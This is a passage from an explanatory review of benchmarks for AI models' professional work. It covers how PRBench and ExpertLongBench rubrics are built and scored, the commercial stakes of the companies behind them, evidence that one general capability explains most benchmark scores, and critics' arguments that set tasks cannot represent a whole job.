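In the example, the faulty answer gets (9 + 6)/(26 + 6) = 0.47, and the same answer without the fault gets 21/32 = 0.66. Replacing the −6 criterion with "does not commit this fault", worth +6, would give the same results. However, a blank page again gets credit, now 6/32 = 0.19. The team uses this version to compare models on one category of criteria at a time, such as legal accuracy, because the ordinary formula fails for tasks that have only negative criteria in a category.

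### Review and rejection

A second expert in the same field reviewed and edited each PRBench task and sent comments to its writer. An automatic check looked for criteria that broke the rules, and staff read a random sample. Finally, experts who had not written the tasks marked every criterion "agree" or "disagree" with a short reason, and they agreed with 93.9% of the criteria.

That figure is high, but agreeing with a criterion is much easier than thinking of it. The reviewers judged whether each criterion was accurate, relevant and well made. They did not write their own rubrics for comparison, so the figure shows little about what the rubrics left out. It also does not show that the total score ranks answers correctly. Snorkel AI, a data company, reports that lawyers ranked answers to 30 legal tasks much more reliably by comparing them side by side than by scoring them against a rubric.

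At ByteDance, at least one further expert checked the facts, wording and weight of every criterion and returned faulty ones until no problems remained. Senior specialists rechecked about 30% of the tasks. The team heavily revised or discarded tasks whose rubrics it could not repair. It had already removed tasks that were unusual, subjective or too easy for current models, and removing the easy ones affects how the scores should be read. It is unclear how many tasks the team removed, because the paper gives the initial pool only as "over 1,000" prompts and the final set has 1,346.

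In the appendix, the example task for education is the script about Confucius and Socrates, but the rubric beneath it is for a lesson on reading digital clocks. The mismatch is probably a mistake in preparing the paper, not in the benchmark, but a second reader should notice this sort of error.

### Checklists matched to a reference output

PRBench and Xpertbench have a separate rubric for every task, whereas EXPERTLONGBENCH (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025) has one for each type of task. It contains 1,050 samples across 11 types, including summaries of court cases, clinical notes and descriptions of proteins. For most types, around 100 samples share a checklist. Experts designed each checklist or helped to adapt it from an established protocol.

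The checklist for a lawsuit summary has 26 items of required information, including the legal basis of the claim and the remedy the plaintiff wants. The right answers for each case come from a summary that a person wrote. One model extracts the information for each item from that summary, and another does the same for the summary being tested. A judge model then compares the two item by item.

Suppose the human summary says that the plaintiff wants damages and an injunction, a court order to stop doing something. A model that reports only damages has written nothing wrong, but its entry is incomplete. One that reports damages, an injunction and a public apology has included everything and invented something. Ruan and colleagues count these errors separately. Precision is the share of items on which the reference contains everything the model wrote, and recall is the share on which the model's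 text contains everything in the reference. The final score, called F1, is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. With a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 0.25, F1 is 0.33, below the ordinary average of 0.375. A model therefore gains little by writing one safe sentence or by including everything it can find.

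The method can distinguish covering a topic from getting it right. In the 2025 tests, models wrote something relevant for more than 67% of the checklist items, but the best average F1 was 26.8 out of 100. The later conference version of *ExpertLongBench* (Ruan, 2026) reports a best score of 33.4. Checking only whether the summary mentioned a remedy would have missed most of these errors.

The scheme has no weights, so a minor date can count as much as the outcome of the case. It also treats one person's text as complete. If the model includes a relevant fact that the human writer left out, it loses precision. This matters less for a court summary, where the documents determine most of the content, than it would for a legal strategy, where two good lawyers might write quite different memos.

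### Criteria drawn from finished work

Professionals follow many conventions that they would never think to put in a brief. Stockbrokers' analysts, for instance, always include a section on risks in their reports, whether or not anyone asked for one. Wang and colleagues at Alibaba Cloud tried to recover these conventions from professionals' existing documents.

The team collected 1,723 public documents from China's financial industry, covering 57 occupations. Each occupation needed at least 20 documents from three or more institutions, spread over at least two years. It excluded academic papers, regulations and company annual reports, because people in other jobs write those. A language model listed the structure, depth of analysis and conventions of each document, and the team kept the features that appeared in at least 60% of the documents for an occupation. A model then turned these features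 into criteria with weights of 1, 2, 3 or 5, and negative weights for catastrophic failures. One criterion requires the separate sources of a fund's outperformance to add up to the total within 0.3 percentage points.

The scoring formula is the same as PRBench's. The team has released 20 tasks so far, with a median of 43 criteria per task. About 65% of a task's criteria come from the list for the occupation, and the rest are specific to the task.

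Wang and colleagues tested whether the documents helped by comparing the criteria drawn from them with an equal number that a model wrote from the task description alone. They measured what share of the standards in a separate set of documents each list covered. For 30 occupations whose documents are common on the internet, coverage was similar, at 90.7% and 89.2%. For 27 more specialised occupations, the list drawn from documents covered 99.1%, and the list based on the task description covered 78.0%.

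This result suggests that model-drafted criteria are weakest for specialised work. The comparison somewhat favours the document method, because the standards used to judge the lists also came from documents. It shows that the method recovers what professionals usually do, which is not always what they should do. If 60% of banks include a certain paragraph, it may be because a regulator requires it or because they copied the same template.

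Real professional documents averaged 73.7 out of 100 when marked against the general criteria for their occupation, which is reason for some caution about those criteria. Three AI agents scored about 70, and with 20 tasks the difference is well within the margin of error. Either good professionals regularly leave out about a quarter of what their occupation expects, or some of the criteria are not requirements. Independent practising professionals could help settle this, but the team acknowledges that none checked the rubrics.

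### Cost and commercial interest

Rubrics are expensive because the time of the experts who write them is expensive. Chen and colleagues call the cost of expert writing "prohibitive". *ProfBench* (2025), which has only 80 tasks in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting, gives the same reason why most such benchmarks are small. Tasks are slow to write, and people with a physics doctorate and industry experience are hard to recruit. HealthBench, a medical benchmark, needed 262 physicians to write 48,562 criteria.

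A checklist for summarising lawsuits took Ruan and colleagues more than ten hours of expert time, but they used it for 100 cases. Wang and colleagues estimate that writing a rubric takes about four hours from scratch and 35 minutes with their method. At four hours for 43 criteria, or about five and a half minutes each, PRBench's 19,356 criteria would have taken around 1,800 hours to write, most of a working year for one person, before any review.

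Few universities can afford to hire large numbers of experts, so companies that already employ them build many of the benchmarks. Several of these companies also sell the experts' work to the laboratories whose models they test. Scale AI, which runs PRBench, also supplies training data. ByteDance says its Xpert platform, which has about 3,000 experts, provides both training data and evaluation.

A rubric written to mark benchmark answers can also be used to mark practice answers during training, where a higher mark makes the model more likely to answer that way again. PRBench shares three authors with *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), which is about this technique. Poor results on a legal benchmark therefore also advertise legal training data. Scale AI, which concluded from PRBench that leading models were "not ready for prime-time in law and finance", sells training data that could improve them.

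Some benchmark builders also have a stake in the results. ByteDance's Doubao-2.0-pro came third on the company's own benchmark, less than two points behind the leader. Alibaba's Qwen was one of four judges in a comparison that included Qoder, an Alibaba agent. However, Wang and colleagues found no material effect when they left out each company's judge in turn. Meta bought 49% of Scale AI in June 2025, and Meta's Muse models hold first, second and fourth place on Scale AI's current PRBench leaderboard.

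The commercial interest is a reason to prefer benchmarks that outsiders can inspect, though none of this is evidence of cheating. Scale AI published all 1,100 PRBench tasks with their criteria, so a lawyer who thinks the New Hampshire rubric is wrong can say exactly where. As with Humanity's Last Exam, the company also keeps a private set to detect training on the public tasks. Outsiders have to rely on Scale AI for any results on that set.

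## The case that one general capability explains most scores

Professional benchmarks cost a lot to build, so it matters whether they provide information that cheaper tests do not. There is a good case that they add little, because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, even when the subjects have nothing obvious in common. If legal memos follow the same pattern, a new benchmark of them will mostly rank models in an order that people already knew.

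### Correlation and factor analysis

These are invented scores for four models on three tests.

| Model | General exam | Mathematics | Legal memos |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 10 | 27 |
| B | 60 | 30 | 49 |
| C | 75 | 50 | 41 |
| D | 90 | 70 | 63 |

A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores go together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Rank correlation ignores the scores themselves and compares only the order of the models. If *d* is the difference between a model's ranks on two tests and *n* is the number of models, the rank correlation is

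*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)).

The four models rank in the same order on the exam and the mathematics test, so every *d* is zero and *ρ* is 1. On the legal memos, B and C swap places, so Σ*d*² is 2 and the correlation with the exam is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. A correlation near 0 would mean that the order on one test did not help predict the order on the other.

Factor analysis looks for a few underlying quantities that could account for all the correlations in such a table. Suppose each model has a single level of general capability: 1 for A, 2 for B, 3 for C and 4 for D. The exam score is then exactly 30 + 15 × level, and the mathematics score exactly 20 × level − 10. The memo scores fit less well. The best straight line for them is 20 + 10 × level, which predicts 30, 40, 50 and 60. B scores nine points above its prediction and C nine below, while A and D are each three points off. The level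 accounts for all the variance (a measure of how much scores differ) on the first two tests and 74% on the memos, or 91% on average.

Researchers work in the opposite direction, starting with the scores and using a computer to find the levels that best account for them. The general factor is the single dimension that accounts for most of the differences between models across many tests. The remaining differences reflect either more specific skills or noise, and B's extra nine points could be either. To decide how many factors to keep, researchers often run the same analysis on random numbers and discard any factor no larger than those the random numbers produce.

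The psychologist Charles Spearman proposed a general factor in people's mental test scores in 1904, after noticing that those who did well on one test tended to do well on others. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) explains that psychologists still disagree about whether this factor is a real capacity that causes good scores or only a convenient summary of them.

### The correlations among benchmarks

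*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) applied Spearman's approach to language models. For the 2024 journal version, Ilić and Gignac took scores from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and had 591 models left after removing near-duplicates. The correlations among the 12 tests were all positive and averaged 0.73, and the general factor accounted for 66% of the variance. Both figures are lower in people, whose test scores typically have an average correlation of 0.45 to 0.50 and a general factor that accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance.

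Part of the difference comes from the tests. A model can answer thousands of questions without getting tired, and longer tests contain less of the noise that weakens correlations. Among the six tests with 52 or fewer questions, the average correlation was 0.63. The tests were also rather similar, since nine of the twelve came from MMLU. Ilić and Gignac avoided calling the general factor intelligence because it might instead reflect achievement, meaning knowledge and expertise acquired in training.

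Epoch AI compared a more varied set of benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 of them (its notes also give the number as 15). It sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median was 0.79 for pairs within a category and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. On these figures, a coding benchmark predicts how models rank in mathematics almost as well as a second mathematics benchmark would. Individual correlations are uncertain because some pairs may have had as few as five models in common.

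Other researchers have found different numbers of factors. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found a single general factor in 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) found three factors in 29 models' scores on 27 tasks.

### One scale for many benchmarks

The high correlations led Epoch AI to build its Capabilities Index, which gives each model one number, rather like an IQ. The main difficulty is that no single benchmark suits every model. In an earlier version of Epoch AI's data, Llama 2-7B, a small model from 2023, scored 17% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. GPT-5 scored 25% on FrontierMath, which is far harder. The two models had no test in common, but they can be compared indirectly through models such as GPT-4o mini, which scored 91% on GSM8K and 7% on a mock competition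 exam on which GPT-5 scored 87%.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe how to turn such connections into a scale. They give each model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, which controls how steeply scores rise with capability. The predicted score is

1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*))).

The predicted score is 50% when a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and 88% when *α*(*C* − *D*) is 2. Ho and colleagues fitted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together to bring the predictions as close as possible to 1,324 real scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Epoch AI then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On that scale, GPT-4o mini was at about 126 and Llama 2-7B at about 98.

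Ho and colleagues say that no single number can fully capture a model's capabilities, and that they chose one for simplicity. The single number still works well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, predictions based on it accounted for 81% of the variance on average. The testing organisation METR measures the length of task that a model can complete, and the capability estimates accounted for 85% of the variance in the logarithm of that length, against 75% for GPQA Diamond alone. FrontierMath alone accounted for 97%, but for only about ten models.

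The current index covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. The benchmarks include GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index, which are all based on paid work. The formula assigns every benchmark a difficulty whether or not it fits the scale, so the inclusion of these three does not show that they measure the same thing as the others.

To predict a model's score on a new legal benchmark with the formula, researchers need the benchmark's difficulty and slope, which they can estimate only by building the benchmark and running some models on it. They can then use the index to predict how other models will do. So even if the general-capability view is entirely right, a professional benchmark can still show how far models are from competent work, though it won't change their order much.

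### The second dimension

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines what remains after general capability. It uses principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis that finds the weighted sum of scores with the largest variance. The first component accounted for about half the variance. Its weights were all positive and fairly even, as they should be if it represents general capability. Of the remaining components, only the second stood out from what random data would produce, and only barely.

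Models that scored high on the second component did well on tasks that require many steps with tools, such as operating a computer. They did worse on video, images and the hardest mathematics. The component is called "Claudiness" because the top five models on it were all Claude models and the bottom five all came from OpenAI.

By May 2026, Claude models still did better in software than their general scores implied, according to Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026). Epoch AI calculates a model's software score from software benchmarks alone, keeping each benchmark's difficulty and slope fixed, as its *Domain-specific ECI* explains. The gap in mathematics may be closing, since the mathematics scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within a point of their general scores.

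The second dimension is small, but it matters for professional work because the benchmark with the largest weight on it is The Agent Company, a set of tasks in a simulated software company. If models differ in anything besides general capability, they may differ in the extended work with files and tools that many professional tasks require. The evidence for this is weak because the second dimension is so close to noise.

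Epoch AI offers two explanations for why one dimension explains most scores. In a "deep" world, a single ability determines performance on every task, so improving it improves the model at all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them, so developers improve them all at once and the scores rise together.

Benchmark scores look much the same whether they rise together because of one general capability or because developers train for many abilities at once. The two explanations predict different results only if a developer neglects one ability. Epoch AI sees Claude's weaker mathematics as slight evidence for the second, contingent explanation, and suggests that developers' heavy spending on specialised training data may be stronger evidence. Developers would have less reason to buy legal tasks if general improvement were enough to make a model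 good at law. If the contingent explanation is right, an exam score predicts the quality of legal work only as long as developers keep training for both.

### Professional subjects in an exam

*LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) found an even stronger general factor in professional subjects. The study analysed 4,272 models' answers to 13,232 MMLU questions in 56 subjects. It estimated each model's ability in each subject, and a general ability that lies as close as possible to all the subject abilities. The general ranking of models had a correlation of 0.993 with their ranking in professional law, 0.995 in professional accounting and 0.988 in professional medicine, but only 0.442 in college mathematics.

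The method raises these figures because it penalises differences between each subject's trait and the general one, to make the estimates steadier. The raw scores, which involve no such penalty, still had a median correlation of 0.916 between subjects. The analysis also gave no weight to about a fifth of the questions, because the better models did no better on them. Professional law was among the subjects with the most such questions, so the 0.993 describes only the remaining law questions. About 98% of the models were community-made variants, mostly of a few base models, so the sample is weak evidence of how today's leading models differ from one another.

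A more basic limitation is that the study uses only exam questions, like the one about underpaid tax, and no professional tasks. Questions about contract law and psychology differ in content, but both require the model to pick a letter from A to D, whereas a legal memo requires it to write an analysis. The 0.993 is therefore good evidence that nobody needs a separate multiple-choice exam in law to rank models, but it is hardly evidence of how well they write memos.

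### Models of different ages

The main objection to the general factor is that many of the correlations come from comparing old models with new ones, as Epoch AI acknowledges. Its data from METR cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and two models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

Two tests can correlate strongly across a mix of old and new models even if they don't correlate at all among models of the same age. Suppose each of four new models beats all four old ones on both tests, but the two tests' rankings have a correlation of 0 within each group. By the formula for rank correlation, Σ*d*² is then 10 in each group and 20 in total, so the correlation across all eight models is 1 − 120/504 = 0.76, which is higher than Epoch AI's median.

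Krakauer analysed scores on four benchmarks separately by period. The first component accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, and for 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards. The fall is weak evidence that models are becoming more specialised, because with four models even random scores would often give a figure near 60%.

Ilić and Gignac's data are better evidence against the objection. They drew their 591 models from a set of 2,415, and the middle half of that set had been on the leaderboard for lengths of time that differed by at most 99 days. The average correlation was still 0.73, and it is hard to attribute much of that to the models' age.

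Some of the general factor may reflect model size rather than capability. In the same data, the factor had a correlation of 0.54 with a model's number of parameters, the values set during training. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in such analyses is largely a proxy for size. Removing the effect of size from Kearns's data reduced the average correlation between benchmark scores from 0.64 to 0.48, according to the summary in Zhu (2026), *One Capability or Many?*. The lower figure is still about as high as the average correlation between mental tests in people, so size does not fully explain the general factor.

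Whether to control for a model's age or size depends on the decision being made. Newer and larger models may be better at nearly everything, and a law firm thinking of replacing a two-year-old model would want that difference to count. It matters less to a firm choosing among this month's leading models, which are close in age and general capability. For that choice, correlations from models of mixed ages and sizes probably overstate how well a general score predicts professional performance. Results from professional benchmarks, adjusted for release date as in Zhu's analysis, would be better evidence.

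## The case that no set task can stand for a job

Some researchers accept that benchmarks are useful for comparing models, but deny that a score on a fixed set of tasks can show how well a model would do a whole job. In their view, a high score on legal tasks, however realistic, doesn't show that a model could do a lawyer's job. Supporters of professional benchmarks and believers in a general factor both assume that such a score can represent how well a model would do a kind of work.

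### From the bar exam to legal practice

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it reported that the model had scored in about the top 10% of test-takers on a simulated bar exam. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, objected in *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, a post on their blog AI Snake Oil, that lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions. They argued that the exam gives too much weight to subject knowledge, which language models are good at, and too little to practical skills, which are much harder to test in a standard format.

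The 10% figure is doubtful. An MIT researcher argued that it may compare GPT-4 with people who had already failed the exam, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Did OpenAI's GPT-4 really pass the bar exam?* The New York State Bar Association's *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive* reports that GPT-4 also did particularly badly on the essays compared with practising lawyers, and the essays are closer to a lawyer's daily work. Models have improved a great deal since then, so these results are weak evidence about current ones.

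Narayanan and Kapoor also suspected that GPT-4's training data included some of its test questions. The training data ended in September 2021. On Codeforces, a site for programming contests, GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems from before 5 September 2021 but none from after 12 September. Removing exact copies of exam questions from the training data would not fully solve the problem, because bar exam questions resemble each other more than they resemble a client's problem. Training on old questions can therefore raise a model's score without making it much better at legal work.

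In 2023, critics advised measuring how well models do the tasks that professionals actually have to do, and studying professionals who use AI tools. GDPval and similar benchmarks have since followed much of the advice about tasks, so critics now have to explain what a realistic task still lacks.

The critics argue, in part, that a capable model is only the start. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) distinguishes progress in methods from progress in applications, and benchmarks measure only the former. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in a newsletter also called *AI as Normal Technology*, list some of the steps in between, such as building products, changing how companies organise work and dealing with regulation. These steps explain why a high score might have little economic effect for years, but they do not show that the model lacks any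 professional skill. To show that, the critics need an argument about the tasks themselves.

### What happens before the brief

GDPval's brief for the touring band's stage plot lists who plays what, who sings with in-ear monitors and who also wants a floor speaker. On a real tour, somebody has to find this out, perhaps after a concert where the singers could not hear themselves. If the accordion has no input, the technician also has to deal with it during the show.

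To compare models fairly, testers have to give each one the same request and files, and they need a way to recognise a good result. They must therefore decide beforehand what the problem is, which facts matter and when the work is finished. In many professions, making those decisions is a large part of the skill, but testers leave them out of the task because including them would make it very hard to grade.

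Hiring more experienced people to write the tasks does not solve this. A senior partner in a law firm may write a harder and more realistic brief than a recent graduate would, but writing the brief is the partner's share of the work, so the test leaves that share out.

A prompt can already contain much of the design work. In May 2026, Google said that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt, for $916.92. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that, by Google's own account, the prompt "ended up being many thousands of lines" long. Google did not release the prompt, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the design was already in it.

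Other knowledge never gets into a request because nobody has written it down. The legal newsletter Brainyacts, in *The AI test law firms aren't running but should be*, describes lawyers who know which mistakes are annoying and which are unacceptable, and when tone matters more than precision. It offers no data, but the description is plausible for any firm with regular clients. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* adds the work that happens between tasks, such as meetings and building trust with clients. It also quotes OpenAI's concession, published alongside GDPval, that a written list of tasks would leave out part of most jobs.

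When a model takes over one task, a different part of the job can also become the most important. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) gives the example of the group's podcast, for which staff mostly prepare by thinking of questions in advance. If a model became better at that, the quality of an episode would depend more on whether the host understood the answers and asked good follow-up questions. The podcast would still need a host even after models had saturated a benchmark of question-writing.

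### Why more tasks do not help

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, similarly compare general benchmarks to a museum in a 1974 Sesame Street book that claims to show everything in the world. The Muppet Grover walks through "The Tall Hall" and "The Carrot Room", then opens a door labelled "Everything Else" and finds himself outside. Raji and colleagues think people also mistook a limited collection for the whole with GLUE, a set of language tasks that became a standard measure of language understanding. Its eight or nine tasks came from 30 proposals, which its makers had gathered in an informal survey of colleagues and filtered partly for practical reasons such as licensing. Raji and colleagues argue that adding more tasks would not solve the problem.

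Some simple arithmetic supports them. Suppose that testers can grade a share *g* of a job, that a model's average quality on that share is *a*, and that its quality on the rest is *b*. If a job were just the sum of its parts, the model's quality on the whole job would be

*ga* + (1 − *g*)*b*.

With *g* = 0.6 and *a* = 0.9, the result is 0.54 if the model is useless at the rest of the job and 0.94 if it is perfect. Adding more gradable tasks would make the estimate of *a* more precise but would not narrow this range. The formula also makes the benchmark look more informative than it is, because it ignores how the parts of a job depend on one another. For example, an analyst's memo is of little use if it answers the wrong question, however good it is otherwise.

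Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, also reject the assumption that a fixed set of tasks stays representative. In their example, a robot built for handball and badminton fails at polo. They would instead measure average performance over a broad range of tasks and add new tasks as they emerge. This would help when a profession changes, but not with work that nobody knows how to grade.

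Raji and colleagues recommend testing concrete, well-scoped tasks in context, so they don't really oppose professional benchmarks. A test of stage plots fits their description well. Their objection applies more to a single score for 44 occupations. They quote the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who notes that 80% accuracy might be enough for classifying irises, while someone planning to eat a mushroom might want 99%. An average over stage plots and medical notes has the same problem, because the two tasks may require different levels of accuracy.

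### Tasks that developers can train for

Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that a task precise enough to grade is also precise enough to train for. Developers can reward a model for success on many similar tasks, and some software for running benchmarks can also be used for training. Scores can then rise faster than the model's ability to do less precisely defined work.

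The same paper argues that benchmark scores can be too low as well as too high. An agent may fail a task it could otherwise complete because a website requires proof that the user is human. In an office, a colleague would complete that check in seconds.

They also doubt that testers can fix the flaws one by one. Many flaws show up only when a more capable model finds a shortcut. The testers then have to change the benchmark and rerun the older models, which disrupts the comparison over time that the benchmark was supposed to provide.

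Kapoor and colleagues want to supplement benchmarks with "open-world evaluations", in which an agent attempts a long task in a realistic setting, such as publishing an app, and researchers study the record of its work. But with only a few runs, luck can matter more than the difference between two models, so the method cannot rank them reliably. It is also expensive. Anthropic spent about $20,000 on an experiment in which Claude agents wrote a C compiler. At that price per task, an evaluation with 220 tasks, as many as GDPval's public set, would cost about $4.4 million per model.

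### A review of 445 benchmarks

The critics' complaint about construct validity applies well beyond professional work. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how developers of language-model benchmarks justify what they measure. The review started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search of titles and abstracts reduced these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini screened out those that did not fit the criteria, which left 522, and 29 expert reviewers read those and kept 445.

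The reviewers recorded what each benchmark's authors wanted to measure, which tasks and scoring they chose, and what they claimed about the results.

| What the authors did | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| defined what they wanted to measure | 78.2% |
| offered evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| compared models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
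| used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

The 53.4% is a generous count, since it includes papers that only suggested their design captured users' intentions better. The 16.0% is more worrying, because without an estimate of uncertainty a reader cannot tell whether a two-point lead is luck. All these percentages depend on judgement. Two reviewers read each paper in a sample of 46, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

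Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Benchmark authors should define what they want to measure and make sure nothing else, such as a strict answer format, affects the score. They should choose representative tasks, acknowledge the limits of any data they reuse and take precautions against questions leaking into training. They should also compare models statistically, analyse the errors and explain why the benchmark is valid. Bean and colleagues apply this list to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and find it generally valid for school mathematics, but they are more cautious about treating its scores as evidence of logical reasoning.

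The review is good evidence that many authors justify their benchmarks poorly, but it doesn't show that a benchmark can't represent a job. Its recommendations assume that authors can do better. It also covers only conference papers up to 2024, so it doesn't include GDPval, PRBench or Xpertbench. GDPval would do fairly well on some of the recommendations, since it matched tasks to official lists of each occupation's work and studied why models lost.

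Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested validity more directly by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. If reasoning and knowledge are separate abilities, two reasoning benchmarks should rank models more similarly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do, but often they did not. In some cases, rankings were more similar between benchmarks with the same format than between benchmarks that were supposed to measure the same thing. Accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, produced rankings closer to those from reasoning tests than to those from other bias tests.

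A benchmark's name is therefore weak evidence of what it measures, and this may also be true of "legal reasoning". But Desai and colleagues excluded benchmarks that need human graders or more than one exchange, so their results do not cover GDPval's original grading or most work by agents.

### The case for a partial measure

People who build professional benchmarks can accept much of this criticism and still defend their use. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that adoption data arrive late. Even an incomplete benchmark can show which kinds of work models are getting better at, and how quickly, while there is time to prepare.

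In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) review GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index, and expect progress on these benchmarks to correlate with real usefulness. But the tasks are well defined and relatively self-contained, so high scores would not mean that a model could do a whole digital job on its own.

Epoch AI is harsher in its essay on its own staff's work, arguing that GDPval is falling short as a leading indicator because the economic effects of AI remained muted after GPT-5.2 reached parity with experts. This argument is weak because a good leading indicator should move well before the economy does, and the essay appeared only about two months after the GPT-5.2 result. Narayanan and Kapoor would also expect slow adoption even of a model with all the necessary skills.

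Newer benchmarks can also restore some of what earlier ones left out, as DAYJOB does with its brief requests. Testers could also supply two years of the client's emails, or a simulated client who answers questions. A critic would reply that somebody still has to script the simulated client, and so decides what the client knows and what the model ought to ask. Medical schools face the same difficulty when they test students with actors who play patients. They still use actors, but they also require supervised work with real patients.

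### What evidence could settle

Much of this disagreement can be tested. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) separates content validity, whether a test covers all the relevant cases, from criterion validity, whether its scores correlate with a trusted standard. Researchers could check criterion validity by comparing benchmark scores with employers' ratings of models' work. They could also give models the same task with a full brief and with a vague one. If the models rank in the same order with both, the work that set tasks leave out matters less for choosing between models, though it could still matter a great deal for whether any of them is good enough.

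Content validity is harder to settle, because people first have to agree on what the job includes, and they may define it as whatever models cannot yet do. If critics stop counting a skill as central to the job once a benchmark captures it, no result could refute them. Forecasts help guard against this. The Epoch AI essay, for example, gave AI roughly even odds of being able to write a satisfactory newsletter article, with two rounds of staff comments, by late 2028 or early 2029.

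A professional's job also includes responsibility for the result, which is not a skill. A lawyer who gives negligent advice can lose a licence or face a lawsuit, and clients pay partly for that protection. A model has no licence to lose, however good its memos are. Whether a person must still sign the work depends on the law and on whom clients are willing to hold responsible.

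## Whether professional tests tell us anything that general tests do not

A benchmark that does not fully represent a job could still help an employer choose between models if it reveals differences that cheaper, general tests miss. Supporters of professional benchmarks expect such differences, while people who believe that a single general ability underlies performance across tests mostly do not.

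Both sides can accept that models with higher general scores mostly get higher professional scores too. They disagree about the differences in professional scores that general scores don't explain. To show that professional tests add information, researchers have to find such differences that are too large or too consistent to be chance.

### Twelve benchmarks on one leaderboard

Zhu made the most direct attempt to answer this question, using a copy of Artificial Analysis's leaderboard from 6 July 2026. It listed 548 configurations, each one model at one setting, such as high or low reasoning effort. Zhu kept the 421 with scores on enough benchmarks and used 12 benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam. Four of the 12 are "economic", meaning they stand in for paid professional work or work by agents. Only 96 configurations had scores on all 12, and the main results are based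 on those.

The label "economic" fits these four benchmarks only loosely. GDPval consists of professional tasks, but Terminal-Bench v2.1 consists of command-line tasks. In τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking, an agent serves a simulated customer, and the score depends on whether the database ends up in the right state. Results for the four as a group are therefore better evidence of how well models work as agents than of how well they write legal memos.

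Zhu set the hypotheses and thresholds in advance, which matters because factor analysis involves many choices that can change the result. File records date the plan to 59 minutes before the leaderboard was captured, although Zhu only deposited it publicly later.

### The structural test

If the four economic benchmarks measure a separate ability, they should share a factor distinct from general ability, and a model that does better on one of them than expected for its general level should also do so on the other three.

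Zhu adjusted for release date before looking for such a factor, much as Kearns had adjusted for model size. For each benchmark, Zhu fitted a straight line predicting a model's score from its release date, then kept only the difference between the actual and predicted scores. This removes the advantage a model has just from being new.

Zhu used the usual comparison with random data to decide how many factors to keep. A factor's size is its eigenvalue, and with 12 benchmarks the eigenvalues add up to 12. Before the date adjustment, the largest was 9.53, or 79% of the variance, far above the 1.79 that random data would rarely exceed. The next was 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57. Under this rule, only one factor qualified, both before and after the adjustment. By this standard, which was set in advance, the economic benchmarks do not form a separate factor.

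Zhu also ran an exploratory analysis that was forced to produce three factors. All four economic benchmarks had substantial loadings (the weights that connect a benchmark to a factor) on the same factor, from 0.50 for τ²-Bench to 1.01 for Terminal-Bench v2.1. But AA-Omniscience, a knowledge quiz with a penalty for wrong answers, had a loading of 0.69 on that factor, higher than the loading of either customer-service benchmark, so it is hard to describe the factor as professional skill.

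### The predictive test

In the other test, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the remaining eleven. One prediction used a single index, the average of the eleven scores, and the other used three factors extracted from the same scores. Zhu fitted each prediction on four-fifths of the configurations and checked it on the rest, re-estimating the factors every time so that no hidden score could influence them.

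The scores are in standard deviations, so predicting the average for every model would give a squared error of about 1. The single index had a typical error of 0.474, or a squared error of 0.225, and explained 77% of the variance. The three factors had a typical error of 0.433, or a squared error of 0.188, and explained 81%. They reduced the squared error by 0.037, about a sixth of what the index had left.

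| Hidden benchmark | Reduction in squared error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 0.026 | 0.010 to 0.044 |
| Terminal-Bench v2.1 | 0.028 | 0.001 to 0.056 |
| τ³-Banking | 0.056 | 0.008 to 0.103 |
| τ²-Bench | 0.038 | −0.011 to 0.086 |
| All four | 0.037 | 0.019 to 0.055 |

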